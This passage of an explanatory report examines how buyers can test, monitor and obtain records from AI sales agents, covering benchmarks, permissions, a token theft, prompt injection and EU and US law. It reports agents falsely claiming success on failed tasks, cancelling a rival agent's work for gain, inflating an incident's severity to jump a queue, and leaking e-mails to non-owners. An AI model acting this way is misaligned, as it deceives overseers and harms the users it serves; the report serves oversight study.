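The distributor could also plant a fictitious product in its e-mails to test whether they are used for training. It might invent a dishwasher called the Velmora 6120, mention its faulty door seal in a few e-mails and nowhere else, and ask new models about the dishwasher's faults a year later. If a model mentioned the door seal, the distributor would have good reason to think that someone had trained on its e-mails or leaked them. If none did, this would prove very little, because models often fail to reproduce text that appeared only a few times in their training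 data.

The buyer has to take the rest on trust, unless the technology prevents the provider from reading the data. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing private inference, which would hide prompts and replies from OpenAI even while its computers process them. This would stop the model provider from reading the hotel's e-mail thread, and therefore from training a model on it, but the customer-records vendor would still have to read the thread to build the prompt.

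## Why do actions across several platforms escape testing?

The distributor has to take much of what happens to its data on trust. It can test only part of what the sales agent does, because the agent's work starts in one company's software and often ends in another's. Even if each part passes its own test, the combination can still fail.

### Who can test what

In the distributor's case, four companies could each run a sensible test:

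| Company | What it can test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model, alone or with sample tools | The vendor's instructions and the distributor's records |
| Customer-records vendor | The agent, in a sample environment with invented customers | The distributor's permissions, mailbox and finance system |
| Finance company | Whether its software handles a valid credit note correctly | Why the credit note arrived |
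| Distributor | Its own settings, with a few made-up complaints | The agent's internals, and anything too risky to try on real accounts |

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) describes a thorough test from Salesforce, which sells customer-records software. Each of its 555 tasks has its own checklist, which may cover the actions the agent took, their order and whether it left protected records alone. An agent passes a task only if it meets every item. The 16 systems tested passed between 64% and 84% of the tasks. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but they can't show what any of the agents would do with the distributor's permissions and finance software.

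Staufer and colleagues mapped which company controls each part of an agent. OpenAI controls both the model and the orchestration layer of its ChatGPT Agent, and can see the setting it works in. HubSpot shares control of Breeze with its customers. All the companies have limited control over what happens when an agent uses an outside tool. Staufer and colleagues conclude that this makes agents hard to evaluate reliably.

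The companies could test their systems together, but there are many combinations to cover. If the vendor's customers use four e-mail systems, ten finance systems and five delivery systems, the vendor would have 200 combinations to test, even if every customer kept the default settings.

### An office with three Meridians

A joint test also needs an environment where the data match across platforms. The distributor might get a test copy of its customer records from one vendor and a test copy of its accounts from another, but the two wouldn't match. An invented hotel in the customer records would have no invoices in the accounts, and neither copy would include two years of e-mailed complaints. Testing on the live systems would solve this, but it would also send real e-mails and enter real credit notes in the accounts.

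Researchers have built simulations instead. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes one from Zapier, a company that connects business applications. The simulation imitates 47 applications. Each task sets up a small invented company and gives the agent a single instruction to carry out alone. The test checks only the records the agent leaves behind, not what it reports.

In an example from Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, an agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and tell the right team. The customer records contain three companies with "Meridian" in their names, and a spreadsheet has two exchange rates, one out of date. The rule about which team to tell is in an old e-mail, and another team also has to be told because the customer's parent company has an urgent complaint open. An agent that gets only the exchange rate wrong still fails.

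In April 2026, the best model completed 9.9% of Zapier's tasks. By early December, the best scores ranged from 43% in personnel work to 68% in marketing and operations. Zapier made the tasks hard on purpose, so these scores don't show how often agents fail at ordinary office work. On a set of simple tasks with explicit instructions, even a small model scored 97% in April.

A separate version of the test distinguishes what the agent should achieve from what it should leave alone. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 tasks with nearly 12,000 checks in total. In July, every model broke business rules, at a rate of 0.46 to 1.26 violations per task. On the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *AutomationBench-AA*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads with about 94% of objectives completed, but it drops to 79.3% when the score counts only objectives completed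 without breaking a rule. A buyer that checked only whether the agent finished the job would miss most of that difference.

Simulations have gaps too. Zapier's simulation has no logins, so testers can't use it to see what happens when an agent has more access than it should. It also reproduces only the application behaviour its builders thought to include.

### A credit note that stops a delivery

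Some effects of an agent's action appear only in the system that receives it. Suppose the distributor's finance software automatically holds a customer's orders when its credit notes exceed £1,000 in a month, a reasonable precaution against disputes. The sales agent issues the hotel's £1,200 credit note and receives confirmation that it exists. The finance software then holds the hotel's orders, so its replacement dishwashers don't leave the warehouse on Thursday. A test in the vendor's sample environment would have ended at the confirmation and missed the hold.

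An action can also succeed in one system and fail in the next. The survey *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists this problem among the challenges of business agents. If the finance system rejects the credit note because the month's accounts have closed, the hotel may still get an e-mail promising the money.

The agent's own report is not a reliable way to tell whether this has happened. When three leading models failed Zapier's tasks in April, they reported success in 72% to 91% of the failures. Those models are now several releases old, but a tester would still be wise to check the finance system directly.

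### Permissions that came with the account

An agent usually acts either under an employee's account or through a service account, which is an account for software. If it acts as an account manager who has been at the firm for eight years, it has every permission she has collected in that time, so testing it under a new employee's account would reveal little about what it can do. A service account often has permissions for every job the agent might do, which is more than any one job requires.

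Kanchi (*Permitted but Unauthorized*, 2026) argues that firms can't simply fix this by matching permissions to tasks, because permissions are tied to roles and change slowly, while assignments can change every hour. She tested what agents do with permissions their assignments don't require. Two agents running the same model worked on shared computers, and each had to finish a software release before a deadline. Their instructions assigned each agent its own release, but the system also let either one cancel the other's work.

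Three older models never interfered with the other agent's work when their list of options didn't mention it, even though they had the tool to do so. When the list did mention it and stated what the agent would gain, and the two agents were competing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered in all 52 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 48 and GLM-5 in 18. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, interfered in none of 100 runs.

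Few businesses make their agents compete, so the high rates are weak evidence of how agents would behave in an ordinary office. Buyers have more reason to worry about how much the rate changed under identical permissions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding an item to a list raised it from zero to 100%, and a vendor could make a similar change in a routine update.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Someone else could use an agent's access to do things the agent itself does not do. Drift is a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its vendor, Salesloft, held tokens that connected Drift to those companies' other software. In August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export data from the Salesforce accounts of possibly more than 700 organisations.

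*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Google's account of the theft, which began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The thieves searched the exported data for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. Google then found that the thieves had also read e-mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. It advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

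Thieves stole Drift's access tokens, which let them read customer accounts, support cases, sales opportunities and lists of users. The agent itself did not misbehave, and Google found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Testing Drift's conversations would not have revealed this risk, because the thieves didn't need the conversations to use the tokens.

A trial shows what an agent normally does, but anyone holding its token can do whatever the token's scope allows. The distributor can check this scope without running the agent, by reading the list of permissions it approved, and can then narrow them. It should also count the vendor's other customers as part of the risk, because a thief has much more reason to attack a company that holds tokens for hundreds of firms than one seller of kitchen equipment.

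### Two agents and one rule

Accountants have long separated certain duties. For example, whoever creates a customer account shouldn't also be able to issue credit to it, since they could invent a customer and pay themselves. Suppose the distributor applies this rule to its agents. It buys an accounts agent from another vendor and lets it create customer accounts but not issue credit. The sales agent can issue credit notes, but only to existing customers.

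Both agents pass their tests. The accounts agent creates 100 test accounts with the right addresses and tax numbers, and refuses to issue credit. The sales agent refuses to credit anyone who isn't in the records.

Then a restaurant e-mails about a dented £5,000 oven. The hotel group that owns the restaurant bought the oven, so the restaurant has no account of its own. The sales agent asks the accounts agent to create one, which it does because the request comes from inside the firm and has every field filled in. The restaurant is now an existing customer, so the sales agent issues it a £500 credit note. On Friday, the hotel group's head office complains about the same oven and gets another £500.

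The finance system may have a check for this problem that compares who created the account with who issued the credit. The check finds two different agents and lets the credit note through. This rule works with people because a second person might ask who this restaurant is. Here, one e-mail triggered both steps, and neither agent checked what the other had done.

A joint test would expose the fault if anyone thought to write it. But the accounts agent's vendor doesn't know about the sales agent, and the sales agent's vendor can't know which other agents the distributor has bought. If the agents find each other through A2A, the distributor may not know that they interact.

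*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same weakness affects any system that approves actions one at a time. In 22 of 60 runs, an agent built on an openly available model took steps that were each permissible but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each step suited the user's task made no measurable difference, while one that considered the steps together prevented all the failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of failure tested, so a better model may avoid much of the problem, but a buyer who relies on the model alone has no safeguard if it misbehaves.

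### Three million sequences

Suppose somebody did build a perfect copy of all the distributor's systems. The sales agent has 12 tools, such as searching e-mail, changing a label and issuing a credit note, and a job takes six steps. If the agent can use any tool at any step, including the same one twice, the number of possible sequences is

12^6 = 2,985,984.

With 12 tools, there are 12^6 = 2,985,984 possible six-step sequences. With 15 tools, there are 15^6 = 11,390,625. At one test per second, testing every sequence would take about five weeks with 12 tools and 19 weeks with 15.

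This count overstates the number of sequences worth testing because it includes many pointless ones, such as six searches in a row. But it also counts a £12 credit note and a £12,000 one as the same step, and it leaves out differences in what the e-mails say, what the records contain and which other agents are involved. A tester could reasonably settle for testing every pair of consecutive tools, of which there are only 144. That would catch a fault that needs two steps in a row, but it could miss one that needs four steps, or one that needs two agents, as in the example of the restaurant's oven.

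The other approach is to run a sample of realistic jobs and count the failures. Suppose the distributor runs 300 jobs and none fail. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The test therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. An agent that runs 200 times a day for 250 working days makes 50,000 runs a year, so a 1% failure rate would mean 500 failures a year.

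The real number may be far lower, even zero. The bound means only that the test can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. It also depends on some generous assumptions:

- The runs are independent. Three hundred versions of the same dented dishwasher are worth much less than 300 different jobs.
- Every run has the same chance of failing, and the agent doesn't change.
- The test jobs resemble the live work, including its oddities.
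- The tester notices every failure, including those in the finance system.

To lower the bound to one failure in 10,000, the distributor would need about 30,000 clean runs. By the same arithmetic, the 100 clean runs of the newer Claude models in Kanchi's experiment are compatible with a failure rate of about 3%.

Updates then start to make the result out of date. If the model provider, the vendor, the e-mail provider and the finance company each make one relevant change a month, there are 48 changes a year, or nearly one a week. A two-week trial would be partly out of date before it finished. Many updates improve the agent. The top score in Artificial Analysis's version of Zapier's test rose from 48.6% in July to 79.3% in late November. But even if the average is higher, the one procedure the distributor depends on could have stopped working since July.

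### When a stranger writes the text

Most of the failures so far are ordinary errors, in which nobody is trying to trick the agent. But an agent that reads e-mail also reads text from strangers, who can write messages meant to change what it does. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Deliberate attacks require a different kind of test. A random sample of jobs can show how often an agent makes ordinary mistakes, but an attacker looks for a job that fools the agent and repeats it. An agent with 300 clean runs may therefore be reliable with honest customers and still easy to fool.

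When tested in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents complied with most requests from people who weren't their owners, disclosing 124 e-mail records, and refused only those that looked overtly suspicious. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index.

Connections between products make such problems harder to find. In *CoSA* (2026), selected combinations of add-on skills led to security violations in 41 of 60 requests, compared with 5 of 60 for a single skill, although the agents completed the same number of tasks. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) points out that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time while real failures cross several, and that defences may fail once information has changed form. For example, an agent may leave out a mail filter's warning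 when it summarises the message in a customer record that other agents trust.

### How the other platform sees the agent

The finance company could help with testing if it knew that an agent was using its software. It could provide test accounts, warn the agent's vendor before changing anything and label the agent's actions in its records. But it received only a valid token with the hotel's credit note. A website's operator may know even less when an agent uses a browser, because the agent clicks the same buttons as a person.

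Staufer and colleagues found that only seven of the 30 agents in the index published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them. Six presented themselves as the ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent attached a digital signature to each request, which a website can check against a key that OpenAI has published. A valid signature proves that ChatGPT Agent sent a purchase request, but not that the user wanted the purchase.

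Amazon sued Perplexity over this kind of access in November 2025. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves and stay on its public pages, according to *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley. Amazon said it couldn't tell Comet's activity from a person's. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's site under anti-hacking laws.

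On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether agents may use online platforms on a user's behalf, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The court reasoned that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the reasoning depended on how the assistant works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and gets instructions back, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. An embedded agent normally runs on its vendor's servers, so the ruling may protect its vendor less.

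The ruling left Amazon free to sue on other grounds, such as breach of its terms. In September the appeals court let its decision stand (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. On 1 December, the trial judge dismissed part of the complaint but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026).

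Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September without waiting for the outcome, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. A test of Muse's shopping on the Friday could have found no faults, but by Monday it had stopped working.

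Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. Perplexity says Amazon wants shoppers to see its advertising, and Amazon says outside services should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon's request for identification seems fair, because a shop can't investigate an agent's mistakes if it can't tell which orders the agent placed. But a shop that can recognise an agent can also block it, so agents' makers have little reason to identify them until platforms promise something in return, such as a stable connection or a place to test.

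### Testing on real customers

Vendors can reply that nobody tests most business software in every combination either. They release it to a few customers, watch what happens and fix what breaks. For an agent, such a trial has an advantage over any simulation because it uses the customer's real finance system, permissions and untidy mailbox.

A staged release is better at finding common failures than rare ones. Suppose the distributor has the agent handle 2,500 jobs before releasing it to every customer. If the agent fails once in 1,000 jobs, there is a 92% chance of at least one failure during the trial. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is only 22%, yet the distributor could expect about five failures in a year of 50,000 jobs. Someone also has to notice the failure. The hotel would complain about its missing dishwashers within days, but a customer has little reason to report a credit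 note that is too generous.

Live monitoring can stop some of the failures that a trial misses. Kanchi tested two kinds of check in a simulated security office, where two agents, each with an incident to resolve, had to share a slot for urgent help. One check applied fixed rules and the other used a model to review each action before it happened. Avoidable missed deadlines fell from 15 and 14 in 40 runs to at most one. But neither check caught an agent that exaggerated the severity of its own incident to jump the queue, because the agent had permission to edit that incident. A sales agent could similarly record a scratch as "severe damage" to justify a larger credit.

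Pandey and colleagues prove that some violations are undetectable by any monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but must not reveal why she is busy. If it offers different times whenever her diary contains a confidential interview, each reply looks harmless on its own. A monitor can detect the pattern only by comparing two weeks with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy ones. None of the six monitoring tools they surveyed made such comparisons. To catch the restaurant's oven, the distributor's monitor would also have to combine the records of two agents and the finance system.

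How far staged release and monitoring can replace earlier testing depends mostly on whether the firm can undo a mistake. The distributor can cancel a wrong credit note, so it could reasonably start the agent with a £100 limit and raise the limit as the agent completes more runs without errors. Where the distributor can't undo an action, such as sending an e-mail that reveals a colleague's illness or exporting customer records, a person should approve it each time, or the agent shouldn't have the access.

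## What does the law entitle a buyer to know?

The distributor can decide for itself which of the agent's actions need a person's approval. But it needs records that the vendor holds to find out why the hotel got £1,200. It has no general legal right to see them. Data protection law gives it some rights, mostly over what the vendor does with personal data. Other laws go further, but they apply only to certain uses of an agent or certain kinds of buyer.

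| Law | Whom it binds | What the buyer gets | From when | Does it cover an ordinary sales agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 13 and 19 | The vendor of a high-risk system | Built-in logging and proper instructions | 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer of a high-risk system | Nothing; it must monitor the system and keep logs | The same | No |
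| EU AI Act, Article 53 | The company that makes a general-purpose model | Nothing directly; the documentation goes to the vendor | August 2025 | Yes, but only the vendor benefits |
| GDPR, Article 28 | The buyer and the vendor | Control over sub-processors, and audits of data handling | May 2018 | Yes, if it handles personal data |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 30 | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | Access, inspection and audit for important functions | January 2025 | Only if the buyer is a financial firm |
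| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause | Vendors that sell AI through the federal government's purchasing agency | A summary of the agent's recorded steps, and notice of changes | 19 October 2026 | Only if the buyer is a federal body |

The distributor invoices in pounds, so suppose it is British and has a sales office in Dublin. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has kept the GDPR's rules on processors. The AI Act applies to the Dublin office. It can also apply to the British head office if people in the EU use what its agent produces.

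### The AI Act's purpose test

Most of the AI Act's duties apply to high-risk systems, and whether an agent is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. A simple program that sorts CVs is high-risk, while an agent that can read a whole firm's e-mail and issue credit may not be. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, education, credit checks and law enforcement (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). AI can also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift.

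Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use, but the Act lists what they must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Article 13 requires instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known limitations and human oversight. Where relevant, the instructions must also explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs.

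Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. That division works well for an agent that the deployer hosts. With an embedded agent, the vendor controls nearly all the logs, so the deployer's duty may cover very little. A regulator can demand the vendor's logs under Article 21, but no article gives the deployer an equally clear right to a copy. The deployer could argue that it can't "collect" logs that the vendor won't release, but courts haven't yet had to rule on this.

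Two other articles help the vendor get information from its suppliers. Article 53 requires the makers of general-purpose models to document a model's abilities and limitations for companies that build on it. Article 25(4) requires the vendor of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will provide. The 2026 amendments extended this requirement to cover AI models and made breaches punishable by fines. The distributor isn't a party to that agreement, so it benefits only if the vendor passes information on.

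None of the high-risk duties covers the dishwashers, because Annex III doesn't list sales or customer service. Its entry on credit checks concerns natural persons, so it excludes a hotel company but could include a café owner who trades under her own name. The product route is unlikely to apply either. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which contains the amendments, confirms that AI used solely for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency or automation isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments mention "Agentic AI" only as a code in a list for the bodies that certify high-risk systems, and that code doesn't make any agent high-risk.

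The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, and these may clarify borderline cases. One duty does apply to the sales agent. Since August 2026, vendors have had to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. The hotel's manager therefore learns that the agent is AI, which the distributor already knows.

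### From August 2026 to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 19, 26 and 53. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500 warns companies not to expect another delay, because the new dates don't depend on the standards being finished.

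Some buyers will wait longer, perhaps indefinitely. The Act exempts a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Legal 500 notes that this test applies to each type and model of system. A firm that buys an old model of recruitment agent in 2029 might therefore have no more rights under the Act than one that bought it in 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

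This exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent that changes every month. If a vendor replaces the model or gives the agent new tools, the design may have changed significantly, and the duties would then apply. But the buyer often can't see such changes, so it may not know it has gained rights. It should ask the vendor for the date the product first went on sale and a list of design changes since.

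### Personal data and Article 28

Article 28 of the GDPR applies whatever an agent is for, and it protects small buyers as well as large ones. When a vendor processes personal data on a buyer's behalf, their contract must require the vendor to:

- process the data only on the buyer's documented instructions;
- get the buyer's written permission before using a sub-processor;
- help the buyer to answer people who ask about their data;
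- delete or return the data when the service ends, at the buyer's choice;
- provide the information needed to show that it complies with Article 28, and allow audits and inspections.

A buyer can give a vendor general permission to use sub-processors, but the vendor must then announce each new one and give the buyer a chance to object. In 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, concluded that a controller should always have the names of all its processors and sub-processors readily available. The distributor can therefore ask which company runs the model and which company that company hires in turn.

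These rights help a great deal in establishing where the hotel's e-mail thread went. They are less useful for explaining the £1,200, because the audit right covers the handling of personal data, not the quality of the agent's decisions. The distributor can argue for seeing part of the trace. The trace contains the manager's messages and the colleague's remark about her sick leave, and the vendor holds both on the distributor's behalf, so the distributor could instruct the vendor to hand them over. The vendor could reply that Article 28 doesn't oblige it to record every step of a run, and that its own standing instructions aren't personal data.

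A vendor may also use the data for its own purposes, such as training a model on the thread to improve its product for everyone. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. The vendor then needs its own legal basis and must explain the processing to the people concerned, which gives the colleague some protection.

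However, the distributor is worse off as a buyer, because it can't instruct or audit another controller as it can a processor, and it may itself have broken the law by letting the vendor have the data for this purpose. It should therefore ask, before the vendor starts, which company is the controller for each use.

### What a bank can demand

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which applies to banks, insurers and most other financial firms, goes much further. Article 30 lists terms that these firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers, which would normally cover contracts for an agent that runs as an online service. Every contract must state where the supplier provides the service and processes data, and the supplier must give notice before changing those locations.

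The terms are stricter when the service supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the firm's finances, its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that approves loans would probably qualify. The contract must then give the firm, its chosen auditor and its regulator unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit, including the right to copy relevant documents on site. The supplier must also report developments that might seriously affect its service. If an inspection would infringe another customer's rights, the firm and the supplier can agree on a different way to provide assurance.

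DORA works mainly by placing obligations on the customer. A bank that signs a contract without these terms breaks the law, so a vendor that wants banks as customers has to accept them. The same vendor could refuse if the distributor asked for the same terms. DORA also shows that vendors can give customers controlled access to their records when the law leaves them little choice.

Even a bank's rights are limited, because Article 30 gives it access to the supplier's records without specifying which records an agent must produce. An inspector could be legally entitled to see the agent's trace for a disputed loan and find that the supplier had kept only the result.

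### A US agency's right to the steps

The United States has no general law that entitles a business to information about an AI agent it has bought. The federal government has obtained such rights for itself through its purchasing rules. In memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, the White House budget office tells agencies to protect themselves in AI contracts, for instance by restricting the use of their data for training and preventing dependence on one vendor. In M-26-04, from December 2025, it tells agencies that buy large language models to ask for basic documentation, including an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model or system. That memorandum is meant to promote politically neutral answers, and the documentation doesn't explain what a system did in a particular run.

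Both memoranda direct agencies, but the new GSA clause also binds vendors once it is in a contract. GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) explains that the clause is a class deviation, a temporary departure from the agency's regulations that GSA can use until it withdraws the clause or makes a formal rule. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* notes that the clause expressly covers agentic systems.

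The clause entitles federal buyers, unlike the distributor, to a summary of any intermediate steps the system records, such as retrieval or tool use. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the vendor must make this summary available on screen, where there is one, and through a software interface that includes an audit trail. The vendor doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning, but must provide "commercially reasonable" means of oversight, intervention and traceability. Because the summary covers only recorded steps, what a buyer can learn depends a good deal on what counts as "commercially reasonable".

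The vendor also has to give notice of changes and problems. Several of the deadlines come from Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026):

| Event | When the vendor must tell the agency |
|---|---|
| It adds or replaces a model | 30 days beforehand |
| A change significantly weakens safeguards or accuracy | Within seven days |
| The model's maker announces that it will retire the model | Within five business days of the announcement |
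| An incident may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily updates |

A vendor must also delete government data at the end of the contract, and Legal 500 notes that this includes embeddings, indexes, caches and backups. The vendor can't use the data to train or improve models for other customers unless the contract expressly allows it.

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted logs and metadata as government data. The final clause excludes them from the outputs that the government owns, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency can therefore see the summary and audit trail, but it can't claim the vendor's full logs as its own data.

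The clause may also miss some embedded agents because it applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of the purchase, and it drops out of the contract if the model is incidental. Suppose a federal parks office bought customer-records software with a small writing aid in 2026, and the vendor added a sales agent in 2027. The 30-day notice would help if the clause already applied. If the clause had dropped out because the writing aid was incidental, the office might have to rely on the contract's other terms.

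### State and city laws that mostly burden the buyer

American laws on automated decisions mostly protect the people affected by the decisions, not the business that buys the software. In New York City, an employer that uses certain hiring tools must have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary of the results. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell applicants about the use of AI in hiring. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years.

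The buyer has to comply with each of these laws, but none gives it a general right to the vendor's records. A New York employer may need data from the vendor for the audit, and a California employer may need the vendor to preserve the scores. California businesses will depend on vendors in a similar way when the state's duty to explain automated decisions begins in January. These laws can still help buyers indirectly, because a vendor that refuses to supply the data may lose every customer in the state.

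In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to give documentation to the businesses using them. The legislature postponed the law before it took effect, so a buyer should check the current text before relying on it.

### From credit notes to job applicants

Suppose the Dublin office needs a new sales representative and 240 people apply. The vendor sells a recruitment version of its agent, which reads the CVs and ranks the applicants. It uses the same model and much the same software as the agent that credited the hotel, but from 2 December 2027 the distributor's position would be quite different:

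| | Crediting the hotel | Ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | The AI Act requires none | The agent must record events, and the vendor must keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Instructions | Whatever the vendor provides | Purpose, accuracy, known limitations and how to oversee the agent |
| Information from the model's maker | General documentation, to the vendor | The same, plus a written agreement giving the vendor what it needs to comply |
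| Sub-processors and audits | GDPR rights over personal data in the e-mails | The same rights, over 240 people's CVs |
| The distributor's own duties | Mainly data protection | Also trained oversight, monitoring, and telling applicants and affected staff |

The vendor could hardly avoid this by describing the ranking as preparation for a human recruiter. The Act exempts some preparatory work, but never if the system profiles people, and ranking applicants by their likely performance is profiling.

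The six-month minimum may be too short for a dispute. In Ireland, someone who alleges discrimination in hiring normally has six months to bring a claim, or up to 12 with a good reason. By the time the distributor heard about a late claim, the vendor might have lawfully deleted the log of the ranking. The distributor could ask for a longer period, but the GDPR would then require it to justify keeping more personal data.

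A sales agent can also become high-risk without handling CVs. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists employee monitoring, performance evaluation, promotion and task allocation among the employment uses. The distributor's agent might give the best leads to whichever representatives answer e-mails fastest. Annex III covers this because it allocates work according to how individuals behave, even though it looks like an ordinary sales feature.

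A buyer is worst off if it skips the recruitment version and tells its existing sales agent to rank the CVs. Under Article 25(1), a company that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider, the Act's term for the company responsible for putting the system on the market. The distributor would have to manage the risks, write the technical documentation and assess whether the agent complies, even though it has never seen the agent's standing instructions.

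The amended Article 25(2) requires the original vendor to give such a buyer sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and provide access for testing. On paper, this is more information than an ordinary deployer gets. But the vendor can avoid the whole duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A cautious vendor will say so in its terms. The distributor would then have a provider's duties without the information to carry them out, and would be better off buying the recruitment version.

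### Purpose or access?

The agent that credits the hotel can read years of e-mail, change customer records and give away money, while the agent that ranks applicants might be able to open only one folder of CVs. The AI Act requires logs only from the ranking agent, because a wrongly rejected applicant can lose a livelihood, whereas a wrong credit note usually costs a firm some money. That is a reasonable basis for protecting applicants but a poor one for deciding what a buyer needs to know, because the buyer is responsible for both agents.

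Disclosure could instead depend on what an agent can access and how much it decides for itself, which IMDA calls action-space and autonomy. A vendor might owe little information about an agent that only reads the office calendar, but a full record of each action by one that can issue credit without approval. The GSA clause partly follows this approach. Its duty to summarise steps applies whatever the government uses the system for, but its duties for subcontractors depend on whether they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reports. Nvidia had an interest in that answer because it publishes models that other companies run, but the principle is sound for a company that never receives the data.

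Industry groups prefer to leave most of this to contracts. TechNet (2026), which represents technology companies, objected that the March draft would override ordinary commercial terms and force vendors to restructure products they sell to everyone. BSA, a software industry association, argued that most of the requirements concerned measures that only the model's developer controls. It preferred flexible disclosure and more responsibility for the customer. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that companies that build products on other companies' models can't compel those suppliers to disclose intermediate steps.

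The legal scholar Raposo (2026) makes a European version of the argument in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, which argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly postponed the deadlines. If vendors of recruitment software can't comply by the original date, extending similar duties to every office agent could add a lot of paperwork and favour the largest vendors, which can best afford it.

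The objection about control is correct for a model's raw reasoning, which a vendor may never receive. It is much weaker for searches and tool calls, because the vendor's own orchestration layer runs them. In its final text, GSA makes roughly this distinction by asking for a summary of recorded steps but not the model's internal reasoning.

Whether contracts are enough depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A large bank or a government can insist on good records, but a distributor with a standard online agreement usually can't. Vendors may provide better records as more customers ask for them, but the index by Staufer and colleagues suggests that small buyers still lacked dependable ones at the end of 2025.

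An access rule would have its own difficulty, because the buyer grants much of the access. The sales agent could issue credit only after the distributor's administrator connected it to the finance system, and the vendor might have hundreds of customers with different connections. The law could address this by requiring every vendor to build in logging, which it would do once, and to make the log available to any customer that lets the agent change records or spend money. Requiring full test reports and a formal assessment for every office agent would cost far more and is harder to justify, but a firm that lets an agent give away £1,200 should be able to see which documents the agent retrieved before doing so.

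## What should an agent's log contain, and can the buyer rely on it?

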